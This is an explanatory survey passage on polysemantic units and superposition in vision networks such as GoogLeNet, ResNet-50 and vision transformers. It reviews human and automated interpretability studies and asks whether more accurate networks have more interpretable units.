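Unit 55 in layer 4e of GoogLeNet, the seventh of the network's nine main blocks, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made it the standard example of a polysemantic unit, one that responds to several things that seem unrelated. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation, which is that the response isn't explained by anything cats and cars have in common.

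Other units in the same network respond to only one kind of feature. In the early layers, a family of units responds to curves, each at a different orientation. *Curve Detectors* reports an experiment that sorted images by how strongly they activated these units. The images that activated them weakly showed edges and angles, which are similar to curves, so any second function would have to be rare. An explanation of polysemantic units therefore has to allow for units that respond to one kind of feature as well as units that respond to several.

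### Three features in two units

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features (properties of an image) than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. This works only if most features are absent from most images.

Suppose a layer has two units, A and B, and the network needs to track cat faces, lighthouses and car fronts. A cat face adds 1 to A, a lighthouse adds 1 to B, and a car front adds 1 to both. The next layer can recover the three features with three units of its own:

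cat = max(0, A − B)

lighthouse = max(0, B − A)

car = max(0, A + B − 1)

| Image contains | A | B | Cat | Lighthouse | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lighthouse | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car front | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat face and car front | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Cat face and lighthouse | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Unit A, like unit 55, responds to both cats and cars, so its activation alone doesn't show which is present. The next layer can still separate the two because it takes input from both A and B.

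As the last row shows, a cat and a lighthouse in the same image activate the same units as a car front. If each of these things appears in 1% of images, independently of the others, a cat and a lighthouse appear together in one image in 10,000. A layer that used A only for cats and B only for lighthouses would never mistake the pair for a car front, but it would miss every actual car front, which is one image in 100. If each thing appeared in half of all images, a cat and a lighthouse would appear together in a quarter of them, and the shared code would be wrong far too often.

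Features that share units interfere less with each other in real layers, which have hundreds of units. A space with hundreds of axes contains many more nearly perpendicular directions than axes, so each feature interferes only slightly with most of the others.

A unit can be polysemantic without superposition. The rotated layer in the previous section stored only two features in two units, yet it had a mixture that responded to both lamps and wheels. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways polysemantic units can arise without superposition. The other two are features that the network represents nonlinearly, and combinations that it represents without having separate features for their parts.

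### How superposition would distort a comparison

A linear classifier could recover all three features from A and B almost perfectly, so linear probing would give this layer a high score. The layer with one clean cat unit and one clean lighthouse unit would score lower, because nothing in it distinguishes a car from an empty street. Unit interpretability would rank the second layer higher.

If real networks work like this, a network could have a good representation but unreadable units, and unit interpretability would understate its quality. The error might also be largest for the best networks. A more accurate network probably represents more features, and if it has about as many units as a less accurate one, more features have to share each unit. For this reason, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compares vision models on features that a second model extracts from their activations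 instead of on units.

*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) puts the problem in general terms. It treats the units of a layer as a linear mixture of the underlying variables that generate images, and defines the layer's interpretability as the average over its M units:

I(f) = (1/M) Σ I(fᵢ)

Reordering the variables does not lower this average, but nearly every other linear mixture does. A network could therefore capture the variables completely and still score badly. This argument assumes that people find the variables easier to interpret than mixtures of them. Experiments with people can test whether some set of directions is easier to interpret than the units.

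### Directions that people find easier to read

Dey, Taylor and colleagues compared AlexNet's principal components with its units in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*. For each component and each unit, they made a row of images ordered by activation across its full range. Each of the 22 participants saw rows paired with shuffled copies and picked the row in each pair that changed coherently from left to right. On average, participants did better with components than with units in every layer, and the difference was largest in conv2 and the first two fully connected layers. Unlike the forced-choice test, this test covers weak and moderate activations as well as extreme ones.

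Components also summarise a layer more compactly than units do. In the first fully connected layer, 42 components account for 80% of the variation in activations, as do 2,782 of the 4,096 units. Some of that gap is guaranteed, because the method chooses components to capture as much variation as possible. Comparing their effects on accuracy is more informative. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components damaged ImageNet accuracy more than removing the highest-variance units.

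The study doesn't establish that units did worse because of superposition. A layer has no more principal components than units, and the components are at right angles to each other, so they could not separate three features stored in two units.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, aimed more directly at superposition. They recruited 481 people online, of whom 392 completed the experiments successfully, and compared units with learned directions in ResNet-50 and VGG-16. For each of 80 units per network, they found a matching direction as follows:

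1. Collect the 300 images that activate the unit most.
2. Record the activations of the unit's whole layer for these images in a table A, with one column per unit.
3. Approximate the table as A ≈ Z Dᵀ, where D holds ten directions, Z gives the amount of each direction in each image, and neither may contain a negative number.
4. Keep the direction that is most often the strongest across the 300 images.

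Without negative numbers, directions can add to each other but not cancel, which suits activations that have passed through ReLU. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, the two will ideally end up in different directions.

Participants then took a version of Borowski's forced-choice test that used photographs as the examples. One group saw photographs selected using units, and another saw photographs selected using directions.

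| Experiment | Network | Correct with units | Correct with directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet-50, with a control for object category | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG-16, with the same control | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The control deals with a weakness in the original test. If a unit responds to fish scales, its strongest images all show fish, and its weakest may show dogs. A participant can then pick the new photograph of a fish without noticing the scales. In experiments II and III, Colin and colleagues chose weakly activating images from the same ImageNet classes as the strong ones, or from the nearest broader category if there were too few. The advantage of directions in ResNet-50 grew from about 5 points to 9, so the shortcut had probably hidden part of that advantage. After reviewing the trials, Colin and colleagues judged that the control had only partly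 worked.

Directions became easier to interpret with depth in both networks, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.38. The correlations for units were weaker, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. If deeper layers represent more specific things, such as one breed of dog, their features are rarer, and superposition should be more common there.

A direction could be easy to interpret but have no effect on what the network does. Colin and colleagues therefore measured how sensitive the score for an image's class was to each unit and direction. Directions mattered about as much as their matching units in ResNet-50 and slightly more in VGG-16.

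The method favours directions in one respect. Step 4 keeps the most common pattern among a unit's strongest images and discards the other nine patterns, which may be much harder to read. The results show that people can read the main pattern in a unit's images better once it is separated from the rest, but not that a whole layer breaks down into readable directions, which Colin and colleagues leave to future work.

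### When the ranking of two networks changes

ResNet-50 is more accurate on ImageNet than VGG-16 (76% against 72%), but in Colin's experiments it was more interpretable only when interpretability was measured with directions instead of units. With directions, ResNet-50 scored 85.1% and VGG-16 scored 81.5%. With units, the two networks were about equally interpretable, at 76.2% for ResNet-50 and 77.1% for VGG-16.

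The proposed reason is that ResNet-50 has more superposition. To test this, Colin and colleagues measured how closely each direction d lines up with a single unit in a layer of p units:

H(d) = (√p − ‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

Here ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the direction's weights and ‖d‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. A direction that involves only one unit scores 1, and one spread evenly over all p units scores 0. The average score was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG-16. In a layer of 256 units, a direction spread evenly over 100 units would score 0.40, and one spread evenly over about 86 would score 0.45. The difference is statistically clear but modest, and in both networks the typical direction involves many units.

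Superposition and rotation can also produce similar scores. In the example above, the direction for "car" is (1, 1), which scores 0. In the rotated layer from the previous section, the direction for "lamp" has weights of 0.6 and 0.8 in size and scores 0.03, although that layer has enough units for each feature to have its own. The experiment therefore supports superposition as the cause less firmly than it supports the claims that ResNet-50's information is more spread out and that units understate how readable it is. It also compares only two networks, so it shows that measuring directions instead of units can change a ranking, but not which way rankings usually change.

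### Sparse autoencoders on GoogLeNet

The usual tool for undoing superposition is a sparse autoencoder, a second model trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large learned set. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, gives the form as

x ≃ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where x is the list of unit activations at one position in an image, b is a constant, each dᵢ is a learned direction, and fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is. Training rewards the model for reproducing x while keeping nearly all the fᵢ at zero. With units A and B, an ideal sparse autoencoder would learn three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so that an image of a car needs one active feature instead of two.

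Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on GoogLeNet's early layers, using activations from ten positions in each ImageNet training image. The resulting features included curve detectors at angles that no single unit covers, and some polysemantic units were split into features that each had a clearer theme. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) applied the method to later layers, which pass their input through several parallel branches, and found features concentrated in particular branches. These examples don't show that the method's features are more readable in general.

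The curve detectors also point to a problem that units and sparse autoencoders share. A curve's orientation varies continuously around a circle. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that both GoogLeNet's units and the features of a sparse autoencoder split this circle into pieces, each covering a range of angles. A modified method, which lets one feature occupy several dimensions instead of a single direction, recovered the whole circle as one feature. It was active for curves at every angle, and its internal values gave the angle. On this view, a count of readable units or directions partly measures how finely a method divides a continuous quantity.

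### The case that units were readable all along

Cammarata, one of the researchers behind the cat and car example, withdrew it in October 2026 in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition in vision networks and that ordinary design faults and weak tools explain most of what they saw. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, and calls the essay an informal "working hypothesis".

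Cammarata now describes unit 55 as a detector of V shapes, a complete change from the earlier account, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese press report on his essay. The unit responds to the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame, the fronts of cars and the spray from a fireboat. Round things, such as balls, wheels and round faces, lower its value.

On this account, the older feature visualisations showed whiskers and fur because ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs. The search for the image that most activated the unit picked up animal details along with the shape. Cammarata's team kept the search close to the activations that real photographs produce, and also studied what lowers the unit's value. This second step helps identify what the unit's weights measure, but GoogLeNet sets negative values to zero, so round shapes can affect later layers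 only by cancelling evidence for a V.

*Zoom In* gave a second example, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a group of dog units in the next layer. Olah and Cammarata interpreted this as the network storing the car feature in the dog units so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now reports that nothing later in the network uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind. According to 高's description of the new interpretation, the supposed dog units detect things that face the camera and look the same on their left and right sides. A car seen from the front fits that description as well as a dog does, and the units' signal goes to both the car and the dog classifiers.

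When researchers first studied GoogLeNet, they could interpret almost none of the units in its last layer. In the main experiment, Cammarata retrained the network with architectural changes that other designers had since introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. By Cammarata's assessment, 99% to 100% of the retrained network's last-layer units are easily interpretable. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller versions had coarser units, such as one unit for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate units for particular kinds.

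Superposition instead predicts that unrelated features will have to share units in the small networks, because fewer units are available. Cammarata tested an extreme case by cutting one early layer, 3b, from 480 units to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. 高 reports that all ten were readable. One responded to curves and rings in general, in place of ten separate curve detectors, and two responded to circles.

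### How a unit grows offshoots

Cammarata proposes that some units respond to seemingly unrelated things because of a process called recursive generalisation. During training, a unit starts by responding to one thing, then extends to something related, and then to something related to that. Each step makes sense, but the last thing may have nothing obvious in common with the first. In one language model, a unit that detected the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

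In 高's illustrated example, a unit that detects yellow rapeseed flowers might come to respond to other yellow things, round things, dogs in fields of flowers and eventually broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would call the unit polysemantic, but following it through training would show how its responses spread from one to the other.

When Cammarata retrained GoogLeNet's original design, the late layers were still messy. The least readable units there had expanded to respond to offshoots, things related to what they already detected, rather than to arbitrary extra features. In superposition, features share a unit because they rarely occur together, so a researcher can infer almost nothing about the others from one of them. Because offshoots are related, a researcher could hope to work out the connection.

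The cause of unreadable units also affects what they imply about the quality of a representation. If superposition is the cause, they are a by-product of efficient storage, and a network may have many of them because it is good. If Cammarata is right, they come from layers that did not learn well, and a network with readable units may well be better. According to 高, Cammarata told readers that better-performing models are easier to interpret. Even so, readability may not be what makes a network accurate, since the same design improvements could produce both.

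### How much the retrained network proves

The change from almost none to nearly all comes partly from better tools. The early studies used older tools on the old network, while the new figure comes from better tools on a new one. According to 高, even the original GoogLeNet looks much more readable with the new tools. Cammarata observes that the original design still gives messy late layers, which suggests that architecture also accounts for some of the improvement. But a fair comparison would have outside participants take the same forced-choice test on both networks.

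The units' new descriptions also need testing. "V shape" is a broader label than "cat face or car front", and a broad enough label will fit almost any set of images. Flames and fireboats are better evidence for "V shape" than cats and cars, because nobody would have expected them from the old description. The evidence would be stronger if unit 55 responded to most V shapes, including ones chosen by someone who had not seen the images that activate it most, and did not respond to cats and cars photographed from angles that show no V.

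The layer with ten units is a weaker test of superposition than it looks. Features can share units with little interference only if they are rare, as the lighthouse example shows, but curves and circles appear in a large fraction of photographs. A late layer that must represent many uncommon objects would be a stronger test. The small networks in Cammarata's 300-fold range are closer to that case, and they too seem to have merged related things instead of unrelated ones.

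Colin's results are harder to reconcile with the idea that units are already the best thing to interpret. ResNet-50 is newer than GoogLeNet and was designed to make deep networks easier to train, yet learned directions beat its units by 9 points. Cammarata could reply that the forced-choice test is unfair to units with abstract functions. A participant who sees four cats and five cars may not notice that they share a shape, and would then score badly on a unit whose function is consistent. That reply would save the claim that units are orderly, but it would concede that ordinary people can't easily see the order.

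The replies published in November 2026 concern language models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons, but a greater number of them, for each piece of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts Goodfire's results depend on and whether the explanations would hold for unusual texts such as gibberish.

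The same question applies to GoogLeNet, where both the old and the new interpretations of unit 55 are based on images similar to those in the network's training set. Drawings, silhouettes or plain geometric shapes would distinguish the two interpretations better, because a plain V has no whiskers or headlights that the unit could be responding to instead.

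## Do networks that recognise images better have more interpretable units?

Studies have reached opposite conclusions. A 2017 comparison found more nameable units in the more accurate networks, but a much larger one from 2024 found that the units of accurate networks were, on average, slightly harder to interpret. The studies differ in what they count as interpretable and in which layers they examine, and this may explain much of the disagreement.

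### Counting concepts in four networks

Bau and colleagues made the first broad comparison, using Network Dissection. They counted the unique detectors (different concepts that at least one unit matched) in each network's last convolutional layer, where most object detectors appear. ResNet-152 had the most, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The four networks rank in the same order by ImageNet accuracy.

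The gaps are unlikely to be due to chance in training, because the number of unique detectors hardly changed when Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet three more times from different random weights. They suggest that depth explains the gaps, since the deeper designs generally did better. The training images also mattered. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks of the same design trained on ImageNet, probably because recognising a scene involves recognising several objects in it.

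Width is another possible explanation. Adding a unit to a layer can raise its number of unique detectors but can never lower it, so wide layers have an advantage. The last convolutional layer has 256 units in AlexNet, 512 in VGG-16, 1,024 in GoogLeNet and 2,048 in ResNet-152. ResNet-152 might lead partly because it has eight times as many units as AlexNet that could match a new concept. AlexNet gained unique detectors when Bau and colleagues widened its last convolutional layer, although its accuracy barely changed.

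Width can't explain the whole ranking, because VGG-16 has half as many units as GoogLeNet but matched more concepts. In the longer paper, Zhou and colleagues added DenseNet-161, which came second to ResNet-152. They also compared the number of unique detectors per unit, which was highest for VGG-16.

Dividing by the number of units probably overcorrects for layer width. The scene-trained AlexNet in the MIT list matched 61 concepts with 256 units, or 24%. To equal that, ResNet-152 would have to match 488 different concepts, about 40% of everything in Broden. A wide layer soon runs out of common concepts, and its remaining units mostly repeat them. Zhou and colleagues prefer the undivided count because it reflects the variety of concepts in the layer. But that count favours wide layers, while the ratio favours narrow ones, so neither fairly ranks networks with such different widths.

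### Do networks with more object detectors transfer better?

Bau and colleagues also compared the number of unique detectors with performance on a new task. They trained linear classifiers on the output of each network's last convolutional layer to recognise 40 kinds of human action in photographs. Networks with more unique object detectors tended to score higher. Zhou and colleagues found the same tendency with three more datasets, two of scenes and one of objects.

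Much of this correlation may come from the difference between two groups of networks. The comparison included networks trained on labelled images and AlexNets trained without human labels, on tasks such as colouring in grey photographs or reassembling scrambled ones. The second group had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and transferred less well. The two groups form separate clusters on the plot of detectors against accuracy, so a line through both slopes upwards even if the number of detectors is unrelated to accuracy within each group.

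Human labels could account for both gaps. Training a network to tell beds from cars would naturally encourage units for concepts like those in Broden. At the time, training on labels also produced the features that transferred best. If so, the correlation would reflect the use of labels more than a link between interpretable units and good representations.

One exception was that the best network at recognising actions was a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, even though a ResNet-152 trained on scenes had more unique object detectors. Both networks have the same depth and width, so these can't explain the difference. Bau and colleagues suggest that having many concepts is not enough, because the concepts also have to suit the new task. The later results support this, because scene-trained networks had better features for recognising scenes, and ImageNet-trained networks had better features for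 recognising objects. A network's number of unique detectors is the same for every task, so it can't show how well the concepts suit a particular one.

### Asking people about nine networks

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) measured interpretability by testing people instead of using a list of concepts. They used Borowski's forced-choice test, in which a person sees images that excite a unit and picks which of two new photographs excites it more.

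There were two reasons to think that scale might make units more interpretable. Networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, so they may rely on features that people recognise. Larger networks also have more units, so fewer features might have to share a unit.

The nine networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two were trained on 400 million captioned images instead of about a million labelled photographs. For each network, the researchers repeatedly picked a random layer and then a random unit within it, so that the wide layers near the end wouldn't dominate the sample. They sampled 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed quality checks. About 30 people judged each unit.

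When shown photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, but people did not score higher on the more accurate networks. No network scored higher than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, scored somewhat lower. Most differences between pairs of networks were not statistically significant.

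When the examples were feature visualisations, scores fell as accuracy rose. That result is harder to interpret, because researchers developed the method for making these images mainly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the most important settings for each network, but other choices in the method may still suit GoogLeNet best.

The 80% score also depends on using an easy version of the test, in which the new photographs come from the extreme ends of a unit's activation range. For two versions of ResNet-50, the researchers repeated the experiment with less extreme photographs, taken from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activation. Scores dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile. With feature visualisations, they fell almost to chance. The units that people found easiest in the original test were not reliably the easiest in the harder ones.

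The harder test would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at its strongest and to something else at slightly lower activations. Zimmermann and colleagues checked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found only one, which tapers off smoothly. This makes a sudden change in what a unit responds to less likely, although a gradual change between related things could still occur without producing a second peak.

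The similar scores therefore cover only the inputs that activate the units most strongly, and the networks might differ more in their weaker responses. The harder test included only two of the nine networks, both versions of the same design.

### A score that replaces the participants

People are too expensive for a study of every unit. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two pictures look to people. Their Machine Interpretability Score, or MIS, estimates how often people would choose correctly for a unit. The calculation has four steps:

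1. Take nine photographs that excite the unit strongly and nine that excite it very little. Add one new photograph of each kind, q⁺ and q⁻.
2. For each new photograph q, compute D(q), its average similarity to the strongly exciting examples minus its average similarity to the weakly exciting ones.
3. Turn the difference between the two results into a probability of choosing correctly.
4. Repeat this with different photographs 20 times and average the probabilities.

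The formula for step 3 is

p = σ( α · [D(q⁺) − D(q⁻)] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If neither new photograph resembles one set of examples more than the other, the bracket is zero and p is 0.5, the same as guessing. The constant α controls how quickly the probability rises with the difference. The researchers set it using the human scores for 5% of the units from the 2023 study.

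Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.5 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.3 and 0.4. Then D(q⁺) is 0.2, D(q⁻) is −0.1, and the bracket is 0.3. (The paper gives α as 0.16, but similarities lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying by 0.16 could never give a score above 0.66. Dividing by 0.16 gives 0.87 for this example, which is in the range the paper reports.)

MIS agrees closely with the human results, with a correlation of 0.98 for the average scores of the networks tested in 2023 and 0.80 for individual units. Because each human score comes from a limited number of answers, even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82 for individual units.

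The researchers also tested MIS on units that nobody had rated. They selected the 42 units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, then tested 236 new participants on them. Participants did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, and the correlation between MIS and the human results was 0.85. MIS is therefore a good substitute for the forced-choice test, but any fault in that test is likely to affect MIS too.

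### What 835 networks show

Zimmermann and colleagues computed MIS for more than 70 million units in 835 networks, nearly all from a public library of vision models. Average scores per network ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. The clearest units scored around 0.95 in every network. Networks differed mainly in their least clear units, and the networks with the widest spread of scores had a distinct group of units scoring slightly above 0.5.

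More accurate networks tended to have a lower average MIS. The correlation between MIS and ImageNet accuracy is −0.54 in the paper's plot and −0.5 in its text. Squaring these correlations shows that accuracy accounts for 25–29% of the variance in MIS, so two equally accurate networks can differ considerably in how interpretable their units are.

The table lists some of the networks with the best combinations of accuracy and MIS. No other network in the collection matches or beats any of them on both measures.

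| Network | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | Average MIS |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.15% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-34 | 72.97% | 0.904 |
| ResNet-50, with group normalisation | 81.22% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02, small version | 85.72% | 0.890 |
| CAFormer-B36, trained on extra images | 88.06% | 0.864 |

This ResNet-50 is 12 percentage points more accurate than GoogLeNet, but its MIS is only 0.007 lower. A network can therefore become much more accurate, at least up to that level, while its units stay almost as easy to interpret. The drop in interpretability looks larger among the most accurate networks, though even CAFormer-B36 scores well above the least interpretable networks.

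The 835 networks also provide less independent evidence than 835 unrelated designs would, because many are versions of the same design with different training. The collection mixes older convolutional networks with newer designs, which tend to be more accurate but also differ in many other ways. For example, many newer designs use layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations, and the units in those steps scored lower than convolutional units. Comparing accuracy and MIS within a single family of designs would better test whether accuracy itself contributes to the decline.

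### How interpretability changes during training

Following one network through training avoids this problem, because the design stays fixed while accuracy rises. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs, or passes through the ImageNet training images, and computed its average MIS after each epoch.

The score was already well above 0.5 before training, when many units seemed to respond mainly to colour. It rose to about 0.93 after the first epoch, almost entirely because of the later layers, and then declined for the rest of training while accuracy kept rising.

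Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that a network can improve fastest at first by learning simple detectors, which more complex ones replace as training continues. A unit that detects blue, for instance, is useful because blue makes a fish more likely. People can easily recognise what such a simple unit responds to. The researchers looked at the photographs that most strongly activated some of the units whose MIS fell most. These showed simple visual patterns after the first epoch and less clear-cut ones at the end of training.

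In AlexNet, by contrast, object and part detectors only began to appear after roughly one pass through the training images, at about the stage when MIS peaked in ResNet-50.

Both trends could come from the same change. If fifty units respond to blue early in training, all of them may have a high MIS, but together they add only one unique detector. If they later specialise in cars, beds and other objects, the number of unique detectors rises. MIS could fall at the same time, because photographs of beds look less alike than photographs full of blue. The two experiments used different designs, training images and layers, so a researcher would have to compute both scores at every stage for one network to test this explanation.

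Zhou and colleagues also took an AlexNet trained on scenes and continued training it on ImageNet. It became almost as accurate as an AlexNet trained on ImageNet from the start, but its number of unique object detectors slowly fell. Several of its units became dog detectors. Broden doesn't distinguish breeds, so a network can learn useful distinctions between them while its count of unique detectors falls.

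### Does guessing give 50% for every network?

The forced-choice test assumes that a person who has learned nothing about a unit will be right half the time. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin's group found that this assumption was wrong and that the error differed between networks.

The problem is that participants can choose correctly by elimination, without any idea what excites the unit. If all the weakly exciting examples show corn, and one of the new photographs also shows corn, the other is probably the right answer.

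For a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer from the 2023 study, the researchers replaced the strongly exciting examples with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, which should reveal almost nothing about what excites the unit. They left the weakly exciting examples unchanged.

| Network | Original score | Score with uninformative examples | Difference, in points |
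|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/32) | 80% | 53.6% | 26 |

The paper reports that ResNet-50 originally scored higher than the transformer, but that the transformer scores higher when each network's score with uninformative examples is subtracted.

How much the ranking changes depends on the correction used. ResNet-50 has less room to improve because it starts from a higher level. Its 23 points are 58% of the 40 points between its starting level and a perfect score, while the transformer's 26 points are 57% of the 46 available to it, so the networks are roughly tied by this calculation. With either correction, a three-point difference in raw scores is not good evidence that one network is more interpretable.

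The same objection affects MIS, because its formula also gives a new photograph a higher score for differing from the weakly exciting examples. The average MIS of each of the 835 networks falls within a range of about 0.11, while the starting levels of just these two networks differ by 0.06. The experiment doesn't show whether starting levels vary systematically with accuracy. If they do, they could make the correlation of −0.54 stronger or weaker than it should be.

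### Learned features in six transformers

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* then compared six vision transformers using tests without this shortcut. Two were trained on labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which are large networks trained for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images and text.

For each network, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the final layer of image representations and tested the autoencoder's features instead of the network's units. They chose 559 ImageNet photographs from different categories and, for each photograph, took the three features that mattered most to a linear classifier trained on the network's output.

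People saw pictures showing what activates a feature, with the active regions marked. In one test, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. A click on a spot with average activation scored 50, and a click on the most active spot scored 100. In the other test, people described the feature in words. The researchers measured how well each description fitted the pictures and how similar people's descriptions were to one another. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

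| Network | Training | Pointing score | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.443 |

All four foundation models recognised ImageNet classes more accurately than ViT-B, the network of comparable size trained on labelled images, but scored lower on interpretability. People were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features despite its low scores, so their confidence is a poor guide to how interpretable a network is.

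Six networks are too few to support the paper's firm conclusion that interpretability and task performance are largely independent. ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of −0.48 with the pointing score, and of −0.60 and −0.48 with the two measures of descriptions. None of these was statistically significant, but with six networks a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 to pass the usual threshold. The estimates are compatible with either no relationship or a moderate negative one, and they are close to the −0.54 that Zimmermann and colleagues found for units. The paper lists the small number of networks as a limitation.

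On a third task, deciding which parts of an image belong to the same object, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.12. Any negative relationship may therefore depend on the task.

Two other properties were more closely related to interpretability. Features were easier to interpret in networks where they were active in small, compact regions, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.99. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, had a pointing score almost nine points above DINOv2's. Networks whose representations grouped things into broad categories as people do were also more interpretable. These correlations also rest on six networks, so they are best treated as leads for further experiments.

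The comparison may favour the networks trained on labels. The test photographs came from ImageNet, and the researchers selected features that help to recognise its classes. Training on those classes encourages a network to form features around categories that people have names for. Bau and colleagues also found fewer object detectors in networks trained without labels, but such networks were less accurate at that time. By 2026 some were more accurate than their counterparts trained with labels but still harder to interpret, which suggests that labels may affect interpretability more than accuracy does.

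### A different result for the last layer

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, report a result closer to the one from 2017. They studied units in the layer just before the classifier, using a measure they call clarity. For each unit, they collected the images that excited it most and cropped away the irrelevant parts. They then used a CLIP model to turn each crop into a list of numbers v that represents its meaning. Clarity is the average similarity between all pairs of crops:

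clarity = average of cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all pairs i ≠ j

where cos is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 for two lists that point in the same direction. The score is high if the crops have a common theme. A second score measures polysemanticity by dividing the crops into two groups and checking how different the groups are. In studies with more than 200 participants, these and a related measure of similarity between units had correlations above 0.74 with human judgements.

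Among popular networks trained on ImageNet, smaller and less accurate convolutional networks generally had less interpretable units. Vision transformers also scored lower for interpretability than ResNets. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a narrow network such as ResNet-18 has too few units for its features, so its units are more likely to respond to several things.

They also compared two versions of ResNet-50 with the same design. The one trained more extensively was more accurate and had clearer units. An example from the study shows how this could happen. The less accurate network used a unit for mop-like textures to recognise both mops and Komondors, dogs whose white coats look like mops. The more accurate network had a unit specifically for Komondors.

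This seems to conflict with the fall in MIS during training, but the measurements differ. Clarity covers one layer near the end of the network, whereas the MIS average covers nearly all of it. Clarity also uses cropped images, so differences in the background affect it less. The training of the two ResNet-50 versions also differed in method, not only in length, so they are not two points in a single training run.

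### Why the answers differ

| Study | What it measures | Where | Relationship with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues | number of different concepts matched | last convolutional layer | positive |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 | people's forced-choice scores | units from many layers | none with photographs |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024 | predicted forced-choice scores | nearly all layers | moderately negative |
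| Dreyer and colleagues | similarity of the images that excite a unit | layer before the classifier | positive among convolutional networks |
| *Capability ≠ Interpretability* | pointing to and describing features | final layer, sparse autoencoder features | unclear, with negative estimates on ImageNet |

Both positive results come from the end of convolutional networks, while the studies that averaged over many layers found no relationship or a negative one. The choice of layer alone could produce this pattern, because an average over many layers can hide opposite changes at different depths. Training for higher accuracy may make units at the end more specific to particular classes, and therefore easier to name, while units in the middle become more complex. Zimmermann and colleagues found that, on average, MIS starts high within a network, dips over the first fifth of the layers, rises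 steadily, and drops again in the last tenth.

The measures also treat variety differently. A network scores higher on Network Dissection if its units detect a greater variety of things, while the forced-choice test gives a high score to any unit whose triggers people can recognise, even if many other units detect the same thing. A more accurate network may well represent a greater variety of things without any single unit being easier to predict.

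The comparison between networks can also depend on whether researchers measure single units or learned features. In one layer of GoogLeNet, the units had an average MIS of 0.912, and sparse autoencoder features scored about the same. In one layer of ResNet-50, the units averaged 0.854, but sparse autoencoder features reached as much as 0.922. The difference between these two layers therefore disappeared when Zimmermann and colleagues measured features. This fits the earlier finding by Colin and colleagues that learned directions helped people more in ResNet-50 than in VGG-16. If accurate networks tend to spread information over more units, part of the negative correlation between accuracy and MIS may come from measuring single units, but two layers are too few to establish that.

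### GoogLeNet as a test case

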